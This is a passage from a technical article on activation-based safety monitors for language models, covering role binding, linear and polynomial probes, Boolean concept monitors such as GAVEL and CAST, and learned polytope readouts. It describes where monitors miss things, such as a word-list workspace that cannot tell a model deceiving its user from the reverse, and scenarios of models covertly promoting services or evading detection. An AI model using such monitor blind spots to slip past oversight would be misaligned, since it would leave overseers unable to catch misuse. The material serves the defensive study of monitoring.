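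A linear readout would be enough if the model had already bound the sender to the holder by multiplying their vectors elementwise. Multiplying any vector of +1s and −1s by itself this way gives all 1s, so the entries of sender ⊙ holder add up to D when the two are the same person and to roughly zero when they aren't.

When a text describes several events, even a rule about named people requires a comparison. Suppose Alice threatens Bob while Carol threatens Dan. If the activation contains only people bound to roles, it is the same as when Alice threatens Dan and Carol threatens Bob, which is another case of the superposition catastrophe. A model can fix this by giving each event a tag and binding the tag to everyone involved. To detect that Alice threatens Bob, the readout must then check whether Alice's tag as a threatener equals Bob's tag as a victim. If the tags are arbitrary, this is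 another equality test, which no single weighted sum can perform.

### How language models match names to facts

Language models can store more information than the examples so far suggest, because they hold a separate activation for each token. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) found that models use tags of this kind, but add them to the vectors for entities instead of multiplying. In a text that says Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, the activation at "Alice" is approximately a vector for Alice plus a tag, and the activation at "France" is approximately a vector for France plus a matching tag. Bob and Thailand have a different pair of tags.

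To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the tags from 500 samples and used it to swap tags in LLaMA-30B. The table shows how often the model's answers after the swap were correct for the original text.

| Change to the activations | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the tags on the countries | 0% | 3% |
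| Swap the tags on the names | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same length | 97–98% | 100% |

Swapping one set of tags made the model attribute each country to the other person, and swapping both restored the original answers. These results show that the model uses the tags, not just that a probe can find them.

The tags also transferred between tasks. With three people and three countries, where chance was 33%, tags estimated from other tasks gave accuracies of 71% to 87% in three cases and 47% in a fourth. The mechanism was clearer in larger models, but on one question-answering task the model bound the facts in a different way.

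When additive tags mark which country belongs to whom, a monitor that averages activations over tokens loses that information unless a later token has already combined the facts. The average contains Alice, Bob, France, Thailand and all the tags under either pairing, which recreates the superposition catastrophe. Averaging worked well for McKenzie and colleagues, but they were detecting high-stakes conversations, a task that may not depend on roles in this way.

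The tags seem to encode mainly the order of mention. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) identified a small subspace that primarily holds this order and determines which facts the model binds together. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) extended this to texts that state several facts about each person, such as where they were born and where they live now. In Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B, a linear map with two to five components could read the positions of both the person and the relation from the token that states the fact.

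The activations formed a grid with one cell for each combination, such as "second person, second relation". When Dai and colleagues moved a fact's activation across the grid, the model's support for that fact as the answer was highest in the cell that matched the question. Disturbing activations along the grid's directions sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect.

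A linear readout at the word "Berlin" can detect that the city belongs to the second person mentioned, but that may not be enough to link it to Jose. To do that, the monitor has to match the position in the order of mention at "Berlin" with the one at Jose's name.

Order is also an unreliable guide in long texts. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. Retrieval by position worked well for items near the beginning or end of a text but became imprecise in the middle. There the models relied more on two other mechanisms, one that looks up an item through the word bound to it and one that points directly to the item. A monitor that reads only positions would probably make most of its errors in the middle of a long document.

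### Comparing tokens

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built a readout that makes the comparison. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", it first uses probes on individual tokens to find the names and occupations. It then scores how similar each name's activation is to each occupation's activation within a binding subspace, and returns the best matches as statements, such as "Greg works as a nurse". The score is bilinear. It multiplies entries of one activation by entries of the other and adds up the products, so it is linear in either activation alone but not in both together.

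The probes were trained on simple English templates but also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. Their overlap with the true statements was within 10% of that achieved by asking the model directly. They also stayed accurate in three settings where a prompt injection (an instruction hidden in the input), a backdoor planted in training, or gender bias made the model's own answers unfaithful to the text. This is promising for monitoring because the activations can contain the right bindings even when the output does not.

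Attention heads could plausibly compare the tags, because they also score each pair of tokens with a bilinear form, but Feng and Steinhardt only speculate that they do. Dhayalkar develops the idea into a general account, in which a query is a cue for a role, the keys are the stored roles, and the values are their fillers. Attention then approximately unbinds the roles from their fillers and returns a weighted mixture of fillers. The account is an analogy and includes no measurements. Dhayalkar says it fits well only when the keys are nearly perpendicular and each head attends to few tokens, but many heads in trained models do several jobs at once or spread their attention widely.

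### Roles in a single activation

A monitor that reads one activation per sentence depends on that activation encoding who does what to whom. The full stop is a natural place for the model to gather this information, because it is the first token after all the sentence's words.

McCoy and colleagues tested whether such activations have the form of a tensor product. They fit a formula that gives each word and each role a vector, adds up the tensor products of these vectors, and applies one linear map. They then fed the formula's output to the network in place of its own activation and checked whether the network still gave the right answer.

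Ten small networks that reverse lists of letters still produced the correct list at least 99.98% of the time when the formula used each letter's distance from both ends as its role. A formula without positions did badly on these networks, but it worked well on networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter. A network may therefore discard information about who did what if its task doesn't require it.

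Tensor products also closely approximated the activations of seven language models. In one test, McCoy and colleagues edited the activation for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. The fitted formula also worked for words in roles they did not have in the fitting data, such as "scientist" as a subject. This is evidence that the models do not use a separate, unrelated direction for every pairing of word and role.

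Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, measured how closely the formula fits activations for sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", using 77 occupations and five verbs. The formula explained over 90% of the variance in the activations of three text-embedding models, but the figure for three language models was lower, at more than 60%. Linear probes for the subject, verb and object that they derived from the formula, without training, were about as accurate as trained probes.

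They also predicted how an activation changes when the subject changes. Swapping in the predicted activation affected the models' answers almost exactly as swapping in the real one did, with a correlation above 0.999. Each prediction started from a real activation and changed only the subject, so the result is better evidence that the formula works for changes of subject than that it works for whole sentences.

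If the tensor-product formula is right, each pairing of word and role still has a fixed direction, and the activation is the sum of those directions. As in a VSA, linear readouts can then enforce rules about specific people in specific roles, but not rules that compare two roles.

None of this shows that models multiply vectors the way a VSA does. *Hyperdimensional Probe* (Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues, 2025) trained a neural network to turn activations into VSA vectors with 4,096 entries that encode analogies. For "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to peso", the target was (Denmark ⊙ krone) + (Mexico ⊙ peso), rounded to +1s and −1s. The codebook had 2,996 concepts, and the training set had about 396,000 inputs. The training targets impose the multiplication, so success shows that the activations contain enough information to construct the code, not that the model uses it. The targets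 also have no role vectors, so they can't record which member of a pair is the country and which is the currency.

### What a monitor can read

Dawlah and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a monitor can detect roles. They wrote 2,400 sentences about three pairs of people, such as a doctor and a nurse, varying who acted on whom, who was mentioned first and the sentence structure. They then tested whether a linear probe could identify the roles from the activation at the end of the sentence.

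They also tested a proposal to monitor only the part of the activation that is easiest to interpret, the "verbalizable workspace". This is a small subspace whose directions correspond to words the model is disposed to output, so a monitor can display its contents as a list of words. The table gives the probe's accuracy on different parts of the activation (chance is 50%).

| Part of the activation | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
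|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Everything outside the workspace | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace of the same size | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

A linear probe can read the roles from the full activation, but the workspace holds little more than a bag of concepts. Nonlinear probes did no better than linear ones on the workspace, as we would expect if the roles are missing from it. A monitor that relies on the list of words would respond similarly to a model planning to deceive its user and to a user planning to deceive the model.

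The workspace may still play some part in binding. Removing its ten most active directions at the person's own token lowered Gemma-3-27B-IT's accuracy on questions about roles from 99% to 74%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Qwen3.6-27B showed no comparable drop, and the result for Gemma-3-12B was unclear because the model also got worse at a control task. Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change the bindings by pushing activations along role directions. These edits had no more effect on the bindings than control edits did, but a check of the editing method failed in all three models, so the edits may have been too weak.

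High accuracy on familiar pairs also didn't carry over to new ones. When Dawlah and colleagues trained the probe on two pairs and tested it on the third, accuracy on the full activation at the end of the sentence was 28%, well below chance. They attribute the reversal to the probing setup. But a tensor-product code would not predict good transfer either. In such a code, "the doctor treats the nurse" differs from "the nurse treats the doctor" by

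(doctor − nurse) ⊗ (agent − patient)

where ⊗ is the tensor product, the agent is the person who acts and the patient is the person acted on. This direction depends on the two people, so a probe that learns it has no reason to work for a driver and a passenger. At the person's own token, where the activation could hold a role without reference to the other person, accuracy on new pairs was 59% to 64%. A designer who trains a role probe on a few people should therefore test it on others before using it in a general rule.

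## How well do monitors work that detect concepts first and apply logic afterwards?

Monitors that detect each concept separately and then apply a Boolean formula can enforce rules that no single direction can. GAVEL, the most fully described monitor of this kind, performed very well on its designers' tests and less well on ordinary conversations. It is less clear whether its accuracy comes from the logic.

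### Conditional steering

An earlier method, CAST (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024, *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*), uses concept detectors to control when a model refuses a request. It builds on activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. Adding a "refusal vector" makes a model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so CAST adds it only when the activation meets a condition, such as "this is hate speech". On the model Hermes 2 Pro, CAST raised refusals of harmful prompts from 19% to 83%, but refusals of harmless ones only from 1% to 2.4%.

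Each condition has its own vector c, which CAST compares with the activation h by projecting h onto c. Apart from a tanh function that CAST applies to the projection, the similarity score is

|h·c| / (|h||c|)

The score is the absolute value of the cosine between the two vectors. A search over the training data selects the layer, the threshold and whether the condition holds above or below that threshold. For Hermes 2 Pro, a prompt counted as harmful when the score at layer 7 was below 0.048, which means the cosine was between −0.048 and 0.048. This condition therefore has two thresholds on the cosine, like the readout that computes XOR from a single sum.

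CAST implements OR by checking several conditions, each with its own threshold and at the layer where that condition is detected best. It implements NOT by reversing the comparison with the threshold. A health assistant can then refuse everything that isn't a health question, and this also worked for categories missing from the training data, such as gambling and malware. But the assistant also refuses any health question that the detector misses, because reversing the comparison negates the detector's result rather than the concept itself. The method worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, which are harder to distinguish from other categories. Lee and colleagues found that rules for adding refusals could conflict with rules for removing them.

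Later methods steer more selectively. *GAPS* (2026) turns steering on or off for each neuron at each generation step. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) combines several fixed steering directions and trains only the gates that control them.

### How GAVEL works

GAVEL uses narrower concepts than CAST and combines them with AND as well as OR. Its 23 concepts, which Rozenfeld and colleagues call cognitive elements, comprise seven instructions to the user (such as "click" or "send"), three tasks, six behaviours (such as threatening or posing as a human) and seven topics. The monitor works in four steps:

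1. For each concept, GPT-4.1 writes 300 short example texts. The monitored model revises each one with an instruction to think about the concept, and GAVEL records the activations of the tokens it generates.
2. A recurrent neural network, which reads tokens in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones, learns to estimate the probability of each concept. Its input is the output of the attention heads in about 14 middle and later layers.
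3. GAVEL applies a threshold to each probability. A concept's entry in the "presence vector" becomes 1 if the concept crosses its threshold at any token, usually anywhere in the conversation.
4. GAVEL evaluates the Boolean rules on the presence vector.

The detector, the maximum over tokens and the logic are all nonlinear. Together they add only 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 milliseconds that Mistral-7B takes to generate each token.

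Each training text isolates one concept, so nobody has to collect examples of every combination. The detector still recognised concepts that occurred together. In 54% of dialogues, at least one token had several concepts above their thresholds. GAVEL detected 95.5% of misuse conversations on average when the detector's input was attention outputs, compared with 82.3% when it was hidden states.

### Combining concepts across tokens

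The maximum over tokens is essential because a linear readout can't implement even an AND when the two concepts appear at different tokens. In a two-token conversation, a threat and a payment request should raise an alarm in either order, but two threats or two payment requests should not. The two conversations that should raise an alarm contain, between them, one threat and one payment request at each position, and so do the two that shouldn't. Both pairs therefore have the same total score, even if the readout uses different weights at each position, so no threshold can separate the two pairs. A linear readout can succeed only if the model carries the earlier concept forward, so that a later activation contains both.

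Using the maximum also prevents harmless text from diluting a signal. A threat that occupies 10 of 2,000 tokens contributes 0.5% of its strength to an average, but its full strength to a maximum. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested this by padding misuse conversations with unrelated text. GAVEL detected 86–100% of them, depending on the category, while GPT-4, which read the text, detected 0–55%. Extra text can switch concepts on but not off, so it can't cancel an alarm if the rule has no NOT. If the rule has an exception for fiction, a single fictional sentence anywhere in the conversation could cancel the alarm.

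The disadvantage is that errors accumulate in long conversations. Suppose each detector wrongly fires on one in 1,000 five-token segments, independently of the others. In a conversation of 2,000 tokens, each detector has a 33% chance of firing wrongly at least once. A rule that requires two concepts anywhere in the conversation has an 11% chance of a false alarm when neither is present. If the rule required both concepts in the same segment, the chance would be only 0.04%, but the monitor would miss a threat and a payment request in separate paragraphs. Real errors tend to cluster, which makes the difference smaller.

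GAVEL allows a shorter window as a compromise. Kramár and colleagues had a related problem with probes for Gemini, which fired too often on long texts when they used an attention-weighted average. They replaced that average with the maximum over tokens or the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens.

### GAVEL's nine rules

Eight of GAVEL's nine rules are threshold functions. The table gives weights that would implement each of them on the 0/1 presence vector.

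| Misuse | Rule | Points and threshold |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Writes SQL AND faulty SQL syntax | 1 each, fires at 2 |
| Election propaganda | Creates content AND electoral politics | 1 each, fires at 2 |
| Tax scam | Threatens AND taxation | 1 each, fires at 2 |
| Phishing | Creates content AND ("click" OR "provide" OR personal information) | 3, then 1 each, fires at 4 |
| Delusion | Conspiratorial AND (emotional OR poses as human OR sycophantic) | 3, then 1 each, fires at 4 |
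| Anti-LGBTQ content | Creates content AND LGBTQ+ AND (threatens OR hate speech) | 2, 2, then 1 each, fires at 5 |
| Racist content | Creates content AND ethnoracial identity AND (threatens OR hate speech) | 2, 2, then 1 each, fires at 5 |
| E-commerce fraud | Personal information AND payment tools AND any of seven instructions | 7, 7, then 1 each, fires at 15 |
| Romance scam | Emotional AND (any of seven instructions OR payment tools) AND (builds trust OR poses as human) | None |

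The rule for e-commerce fraud needs large weights because all seven instructions together must not make up for missing payment tools. If a designer used these weights to add up noisy linear readings, with 4,096 dimensions and 50 active concepts as in the earlier examples, the noise would be 1.1 points and the margin only half a point. The readout would be wrong on about a third of its hardest texts. GAVEL largely avoids these errors by using a separate threshold for each concept.

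No choice of weights implements the romance rule. Suppose the model uses emotional language in four conversations. The rule fires in the first, where the model also builds trust and tells the user to buy something, and in the second, where it also poses as a human and tells the user to click a link. It doesn't fire in the third, where the model only adds telling the user to buy and to click, or in the fourth, where it only adds building trust and posing as a human. The first two conversations contain the same concepts in total as the last two, so the rule fails the summability test. The rule would become a three-way AND if one detector caught either building trust or posing as a human, and another caught either telling the user to buy or telling the user to click.

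An alarm that fires whenever any of the nine rules fires isn't a threshold function either. The rules for SQL injection and tax scams share no concepts, and no rule fires on an assistant that writes a query for a tax database, or on a fictional hacker who makes threats and types faulty SQL.

GAVEL's rule language includes NOT, but none of the nine rules uses it. The published results therefore don't show how well the monitor handles exceptions for fiction, jokes or news.

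### How well GAVEL performed

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested the rules mainly on Mistral-7B. For each type of misuse, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 misuse conversations and 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects. The researchers used 50 of the 150 misuse conversations for each type to set thresholds. They also used 1,000 ordinary conversations from the public collections UltraChat (chats with an AI assistant) and DialogSum (everyday dialogues). The table compares GAVEL with two other methods that read activations.

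| Method | Average AUC | False positives, related subjects | False positives, UltraChat | False positives, DialogSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | Under 1% | 8.8% | 0.8% |
| Classifier trained on each misuse category | 0.97 | 7% | 3% | 0% |
| CAST, without the steering step | 0.68 | 60% | 2% | 61% |

The classifier is the most useful comparison because it reads the same attention outputs as GAVEL but learns whole categories of misuse instead of separate concepts. GAVEL raised far fewer false alarms on related subjects, but about three quarters of the classifier's false alarms on those subjects came from two categories, phishing and elections, where its rates were 35% and 12%. On ordinary conversations from UltraChat, GAVEL raised about three times as many false alarms as the classifier.

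One possible reason is that four of the nine rules require the concept "creates content", and people often ask assistants to create content. Another is that an ordinary conversation can set off any of the nine rules, whereas the harmless conversations for a category mainly test that category's rule. A false-positive rate of 8.8% would be too high for most uses. If one conversation in 1,000 were misuse and GAVEL caught 94% of those, only about 1% of its alarms would be for actual misuse.

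The result for CAST probably understates how well the method works. Its AUC for tax scams was 0.08, and reversing the comparison would make it 0.92. Lee and colleagues choose the direction of comparison separately for each condition, and doing so here would raise the average AUC from 0.68 to about 0.82. The thresholds were also poor. For e-commerce fraud, CAST had an AUC of 0.94 but a false-positive rate of 96%, so a better threshold would have separated most of the conversations.

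Some widely used moderation tools, which read text instead of activations, also did worse than GAVEL. Rozenfeld and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.87 and a false-positive rate of 3% for Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta. But GPT-4, which is now several generations old, performed about as well as GAVEL on conversations with no evasion attempts.

GAVEL caught 73% of conversations in which an assistant covertly promotes a medical service while giving advice, with 1% false positives. GPT-4 caught 24%, with no false positives. The rule for these conversations was healthcare AND (deceptive OR promoting) AND (builds trust OR plays a role), which has the same structure as the romance rule and so isn't a threshold function either. GPT-4 did better on tax scams in which the model had instructions to avoid detection, catching 91% compared with 71% for GAVEL.

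### Limits of the evidence

The main tests may be easier than real use. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the test conversations, so the two may share a style that the detector recognises. The same researchers chose the types of misuse, wrote the rules and designed the tests. GAVEL caught 76% to 98% of harmful examples in samples from three outside benchmarks, using concepts and rules that its software generated automatically. These figures don't include false alarms, and a monitor can reach a high detection rate by raising many of them.

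GAVEL's false-positive rates also vary between experiments. For e-commerce fraud, the rate is 0% in the main results, 4% in the comparison with GPT-4 and 14% in the experiment that compared attention outputs with hidden states. For racist content, the rates are 0%, 2% and 9%. The experiments may have used different thresholds or training runs, but the method does not consistently keep false positives near zero.

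A written rule may also describe the monitor's behaviour inaccurately. GPT-4 flagged 30% of the harmless conversations about elections when given the definitions behind GAVEL's rules, and none without them. This is understandable because the rule, taken literally, covers any article about an election. GAVEL flagged only 1%. Its detectors may have learned narrower concepts than "creates content" or "electoral politics", which would help on this test but make the written rule a less reliable description of what GAVEL flags.

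A continuous score makes it easier to adjust the monitor's sensitivity. For an AND of k concepts, GAVEL can use the geometric mean of their probabilities, which is the kth root of the product. With probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01, the geometric mean is only 0.21 because one concept is almost certainly missing. The ordinary average is 0.66, which is higher than the 0.6 for a text where all three probabilities are 0.6. The logarithm of the geometric mean is the average of the probabilities' logarithms, which is a weighted sum computed after a nonlinear step for each concept.

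None of these experiments compares linear and nonlinear versions of the same rule. For eight of the nine rules, replacing the Boolean formula with a weighted sum of the presence vector wouldn't change any decision. The comparison that matters is with a single weighted sum of the activations, which Rozenfeld and colleagues didn't test on these rules.

### Logic over sparse-autoencoder features

A monitor can use the directions that a sparse autoencoder has already learned, instead of a separately trained detector for each concept. In *LLMSymGuard*, Aswal and Hudelot (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on a Llama model with 1.2 billion parameters. They kept 134 features that responded to meaningful content in harmful prompts, gave each a threshold and compared several rules for combining them. The table shows the best version of each rule from a search over settings, on 250 harmful and 250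 harmless prompts.

| Rule | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All 134 features fire | 0% | 0% |
| Any feature fires | 93% | 91% |
| Features fire at least 8 times in total | 83% | 41% |
| Features fire at least 10 times in total | 70% | 24% |
| At least 8 features fire on the same token | 79% | 22% |

The OR over all features fails because a single wrong firing on any token flags the prompt. In a prompt of 30 tokens, 134 features have 4,020 chances to fire, and one wrong firing in every 1,650 chances is enough to flag 91% of harmless prompts. Requiring eight features to fire on the same token halves the false positives of the eight-firing count and lowers detection by only four percentage points, but the resulting false-positive rate of 22% is still far too high for practical use. The features came from the model's first layer, and a deeper layer might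 have represented harmful content better.

*GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) comes closest to the comparison missing from the GAVEL experiments. It built small circuits of AND, OR, NOT and XOR gates for 24 text-classification tasks on Gemma-2-9B, including spam, toxicity and sentiment. Each circuit input was whether a sparse-autoencoder feature fires at the last token, at any token or at least twice. The best method with at most five gates used an average of 3.8 features and reached 80.5% accuracy.

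They then gave the same yes-or-no inputs to logistic regression, a decision tree, a small neural network and a more complex tree-based method. All four scored between 80.4% and 80.6%. Logistic regression thresholds a weighted sum, so Boolean logic gave no measurable advantage over a weighted sum once the features were converted to 0s and 1s.

The way Spanioli and David choose features may partly explain this. They rank each feature by how much its firing rate differs between positive and negative examples. If a task were the XOR of two independent features that each fire half the time, both would fire equally often on positive and negative examples and would rank last. The selection therefore tends to discard features that would need XOR gates, even though the circuits can use those gates.

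An ordinary linear probe was more accurate than the circuits, even though the circuits could use every token and all 42 layers. The probe, a logistic regression on the raw activation at layer 20 and the last token, averaged 83.8%. When the circuits were limited to the same layer and token, their accuracy fell to 74.0%. Turning features into 0s and 1s removes noise but also discards information, and a few binary features may not keep enough of it. In the task of detecting sadness in tweets, 95% of examples had the same values on the top eight features as an example with the opposite label, so no logic over those features could classify them all correctly.

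The circuits did best on tasks where the answer depends on which concepts a text contains. On 13 such tasks, they beat a linear probe over all 16,000 sparse-autoencoder features by an average of 2.6 percentage points. On 11 tasks that require comparing sentences or relating concepts, they trailed it by 5.6 points. We would expect this if a list of detected concepts omits who does what to whom.

Running 1,000 of the circuits at once slowed text generation by only 2–3%. The circuits are short enough to read, but reading one doesn't always explain its decisions. For example, one circuit judged whether sentences were grammatical with 80% accuracy, using features whose automatically generated descriptions mention legal terms and financial performance. The descriptions may be wrong, or the circuit may rely on a shortcut in the dataset.

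## What do learned nonlinear readouts add, and what do they cost?

A designer can train a nonlinear readout on texts labeled only "fire" or "don't fire", without writing a formula over detected concepts. Such a readout can learn XORs and lists of unrelated rules that no linear probe can represent. On real safety tasks, however, the measured gains over linear probes are usually about one percentage point. Changing a probe's layer or how it pools tokens can matter as much.

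### The least nonlinearity each rule needs

The table assumes that every concept reads exactly 0 or 1.

| Rule | Simple readout that works |
|---|---|
| One AND, one OR, or one AND with exceptions | One weighted sum and one threshold |
| M unrelated rules of two concepts each | M weighted sums, each with its own threshold |
| XOR of two concepts | Two weighted sums with thresholds, or the square of one |
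| "The sender is the account holder", for any customer | A weighted sum of squared entries |
| XOR of n concepts | A polynomial of degree n, or n hidden threshold units |

A readout with several weighted sums can fire when any of them crosses its threshold. Each sum and its threshold define a hyperplane, and the texts on which the readout should not fire lie in a polytope, a region with flat sides. The list of extortion and phishing rules needs two hyperplanes. A list of M such rules needs M, because a sum with no false alarms on mixed pairs can catch only one rule. XOR also needs two. If a stands for a payment and b for a log entry, a − b > 0.5 catches a payment without a log entry, and b − a > 0.5 catches a log entry without a payment.

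Enough hyperplanes can implement any Boolean rule, because each combination of 0s and 1s is a corner of a cube and one hyperplane can cut off one corner. But an XOR of n concepts, which fires when an odd number of them are present, needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ hyperplanes, or 512 for ten concepts. Any two different combinations that should fire differ in at least two places, because both have an odd number of concepts. Swapping their values in one of those places produces two combinations with an even number of concepts, which should not fire. The swap doesn't change the sum of the two scores a hyperplane assigns, so if both original combinations score above its threshold, at least one of the new ones does too. Each hyperplane can therefore catch only one combination without raising a false alarm.

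A polytope also fails when a text that should trigger the rule lies among texts that should not. In the earlier example of faint readings, the text with both concepts was inside the triangle formed by the other three texts, so any polytope that contains those three also contains it. The readout therefore needs a nonlinear step before the hyperplanes.

A quadratic readout handles XOR with one extra term, since (a − b)² is 1 when exactly one concept is present and 0 otherwise. The earlier test for whether a sender is the account holder is also quadratic, because multiplying the two unbound vectors and summing the result gives a weighted sum of the activation's squared entries.

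A small hidden layer can implement a list of rules by computing ReLU(a + b − 1) for each rule and adding the outputs. With 20 rules and 4,096 dimensions, this takes about 82,000 weights, almost the same as 20 separate hyperplanes. A hidden layer can also subtract outputs, so a single fiction detector can cancel all the rules. For an XOR of n concepts, n hidden units with thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and so on can count how many concepts are present. Alternately adding and subtracting their outputs gives 1 for odd counts and 0 for even ones.

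A hyperplane for an eight-way AND is as sensitive to crosstalk as any other weighted sum. A learned readout that gives each concept its own threshold needs a separate unit for each concept and another step to combine the units' outputs.

### Why n-way XOR needs a polynomial of degree n

Minsky and Papert's theorem on parity sets a lower limit on the degree of a polynomial readout. The proof has four steps:

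1. Suppose a polynomial of degree d is positive when an odd number of the n concepts are present and negative otherwise.
2. Average it over every reordering of the concepts. Reordering doesn't change how many are present, so the average still has the right sign, and it depends only on their number, t.
3. This average is a polynomial in t of degree at most d. For example, the average of xᵢxⱼ over all pairs is t(t − 1)/(n(n − 1)).
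4. The average is negative at t = 0, positive at 1, negative at 2, and so on up to n. It therefore crosses zero at least n times, so its degree is at least n.

Under the additive model, every entry of the activation is a weighted sum of concepts. A polynomial of degree d in the activation is therefore a polynomial of degree at most d in the concepts, so it cannot compute a function of the concepts that requires a higher degree. For example, a fifth-degree readout cannot compute an XOR of six concepts unless the model has already combined some of them. Hidden threshold units avoid this limit because a threshold is not a polynomial.

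### How many weights?

A full quadratic readout has a weight for every pair of entries. *Beyond Linear Probes* avoids this by choosing R directions u₁, …, u_R and adding

λ₁(u₁·a)² + … + λ_R(u_R·a)²

to the linear score, where the λs are learned weights. Each term is the square of an ordinary linear readout. Higher degrees use further sets of directions and raise the readings to the third, fourth or fifth power. With D = 4,096 and R = 64, the counts are:

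| Readout | Weights, including the threshold |
|---|---|
| Linear | 4,097 |
| Quadratic, 64 directions | 266,305 |
| Degree five, 64 directions for each degree above one | 1,052,929 |
| Full quadratic, counting each pair once | 8,394,753 |
| Full polynomial of degree five | About 10¹⁶ |

A single XOR needs only one direction, but the equality test weights every squared entry, so 64 directions can only approximate it. A product of two numbers takes two squares, since xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. The 64 directions therefore give 32 products, enough to compare 32 numbers per person, which are a compressed version of each identity.

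Learned nonlinear readouts add little computation. For a model with 27 billion parameters and 5,376 dimensions, the fifth-degree readout in *Beyond Linear Probes* has about 1.4 million weights, or 0.005% of the model's size. The main drawbacks are that these readouts need training data, train less predictably and are harder to inspect.

### Measured gains on safety tasks

*Beyond Linear Probes* tested these polynomials on WildGuardMix, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them adversarial. It used 86,800 prompts for training and 1,700 for testing. The table gives F1 scores on the test prompts. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and a perfect score is 100. The hidden-layer network has about as many weights as the fifth-degree polynomial.

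| Model | Linear | Quadratic only | Hidden layer | Degree five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The fifth-degree polynomial scored between 0.04 and 1.35 points higher than the linear probe. Pooling can't explain the difference, because every probe used the average activation over the prompt's tokens. The choice of layer explains much of it for Llama-3.2-3B. The table reports that model's scores at layer 16, where the polynomial gained 1.24 points. At layer 12, the linear probe scored 84.62 and the polynomial 84.78, a gain of 0.16 points. Layer 12 may already contain combinations that the polynomial has to compute at layer 16.

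The polynomial closed 24% to 44% of the gap between the linear probe's F1 and a perfect score on validation prompts, which were randomly held out from the training data, but at most 10% on the test prompts. Much of what the extra terms learned therefore seems specific to the training data, although disputed labels in the test set could also limit every probe's score.

Results on other datasets were more favourable. One test applied probes trained on WildGuardMix with Gemma-3-27B-IT to ToxicChat, a collection of user prompts. The polynomial caught 82% of the toxic prompts and wrongly flagged 8% of the others, compared with 79% and 12.5% for the linear probe. Moving the linear probe's threshold could not have improved both figures at once. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the polynomial raised accuracy from 73.0% to 74.9%.

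It is unclear whether these gains come from combining concepts. In WildGuardMix, accuracy improved most on prompts about social stereotypes and individuals' private information, by almost ten points. Both plausibly involve conjunctions, such as a named person AND a private detail. But a polynomial with one direction per degree often failed to beat the linear probe, which suggests that the gains come from many small corrections rather than from capturing a single XOR that the linear probe missed.

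The researchers also calculated how much each pair of activation entries contributed to the score. For a request for instructions to make a nuclear bomb, which scored 18.11, two of the strongest pairs added only 0.005 each. Superposition spreads a concept over many entries, so pairs of entries are a poor guide to pairs of concepts. A designer who knows the concept directions could instead compute

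2λ₁(u₁·v_a)(u₁·v_b) + … + 2λ_R(u_R·v_a)(u_R·v_b)

This is the extra score that the quadratic terms give a text for containing both a and b. A value near zero would mean that the quadratic terms treat the two concepts separately.

### What several hyperplanes add

The evidence that combining boundaries helps is stronger when a monitor has to catch many kinds of harm. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) trained polytopes using only the labels "safe" and "unsafe". Their readout passes the activation through one layer of ReLUs and flags the text if the layer's output crosses any of K hyperplanes. During training, safe texts must stay inside all K hyperplanes, and the algorithm assigns each unsafe text to one hyperplane that must catch it.

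On 14 harm categories from the BeaverTails dataset, average accuracy for Ministral-8B rose from 76.8% with one hyperplane to 82.5% with 40. The single-hyperplane readout also had the ReLU layer, so the improvement comes from using more hyperplanes. Even without category labels, some hyperplanes specialised in topics such as kidnapping, sexual content or bullying. We would expect this if the label "unsafe" is an OR of fairly unrelated conditions. Accuracy stopped improving after about 30 hyperplanes, and many hyperplanes rarely flagged anything.

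A polytope is not necessarily the most accurate nonlinear readout. In experiments with adversarial prompts, Chen and colleagues compared it with ordinary neural networks:

| Readout | Llama-2-7B | Ministral-8B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polytope | 91.2% | 90.8% | 84.0% |
| Network of the same size | 97.3% | 92.9% | 87.6% |
| Network with five more layers | 91.1% | 90.7% | 86.1% |

The extra layers lowered accuracy for all three models, and results for Llama-2-7B varied by about seven points between runs. The polytope was more useful for steering. Moving activations back inside it cut the success rate of attacks on Llama-2-7B from 12.9% to 0.3%.

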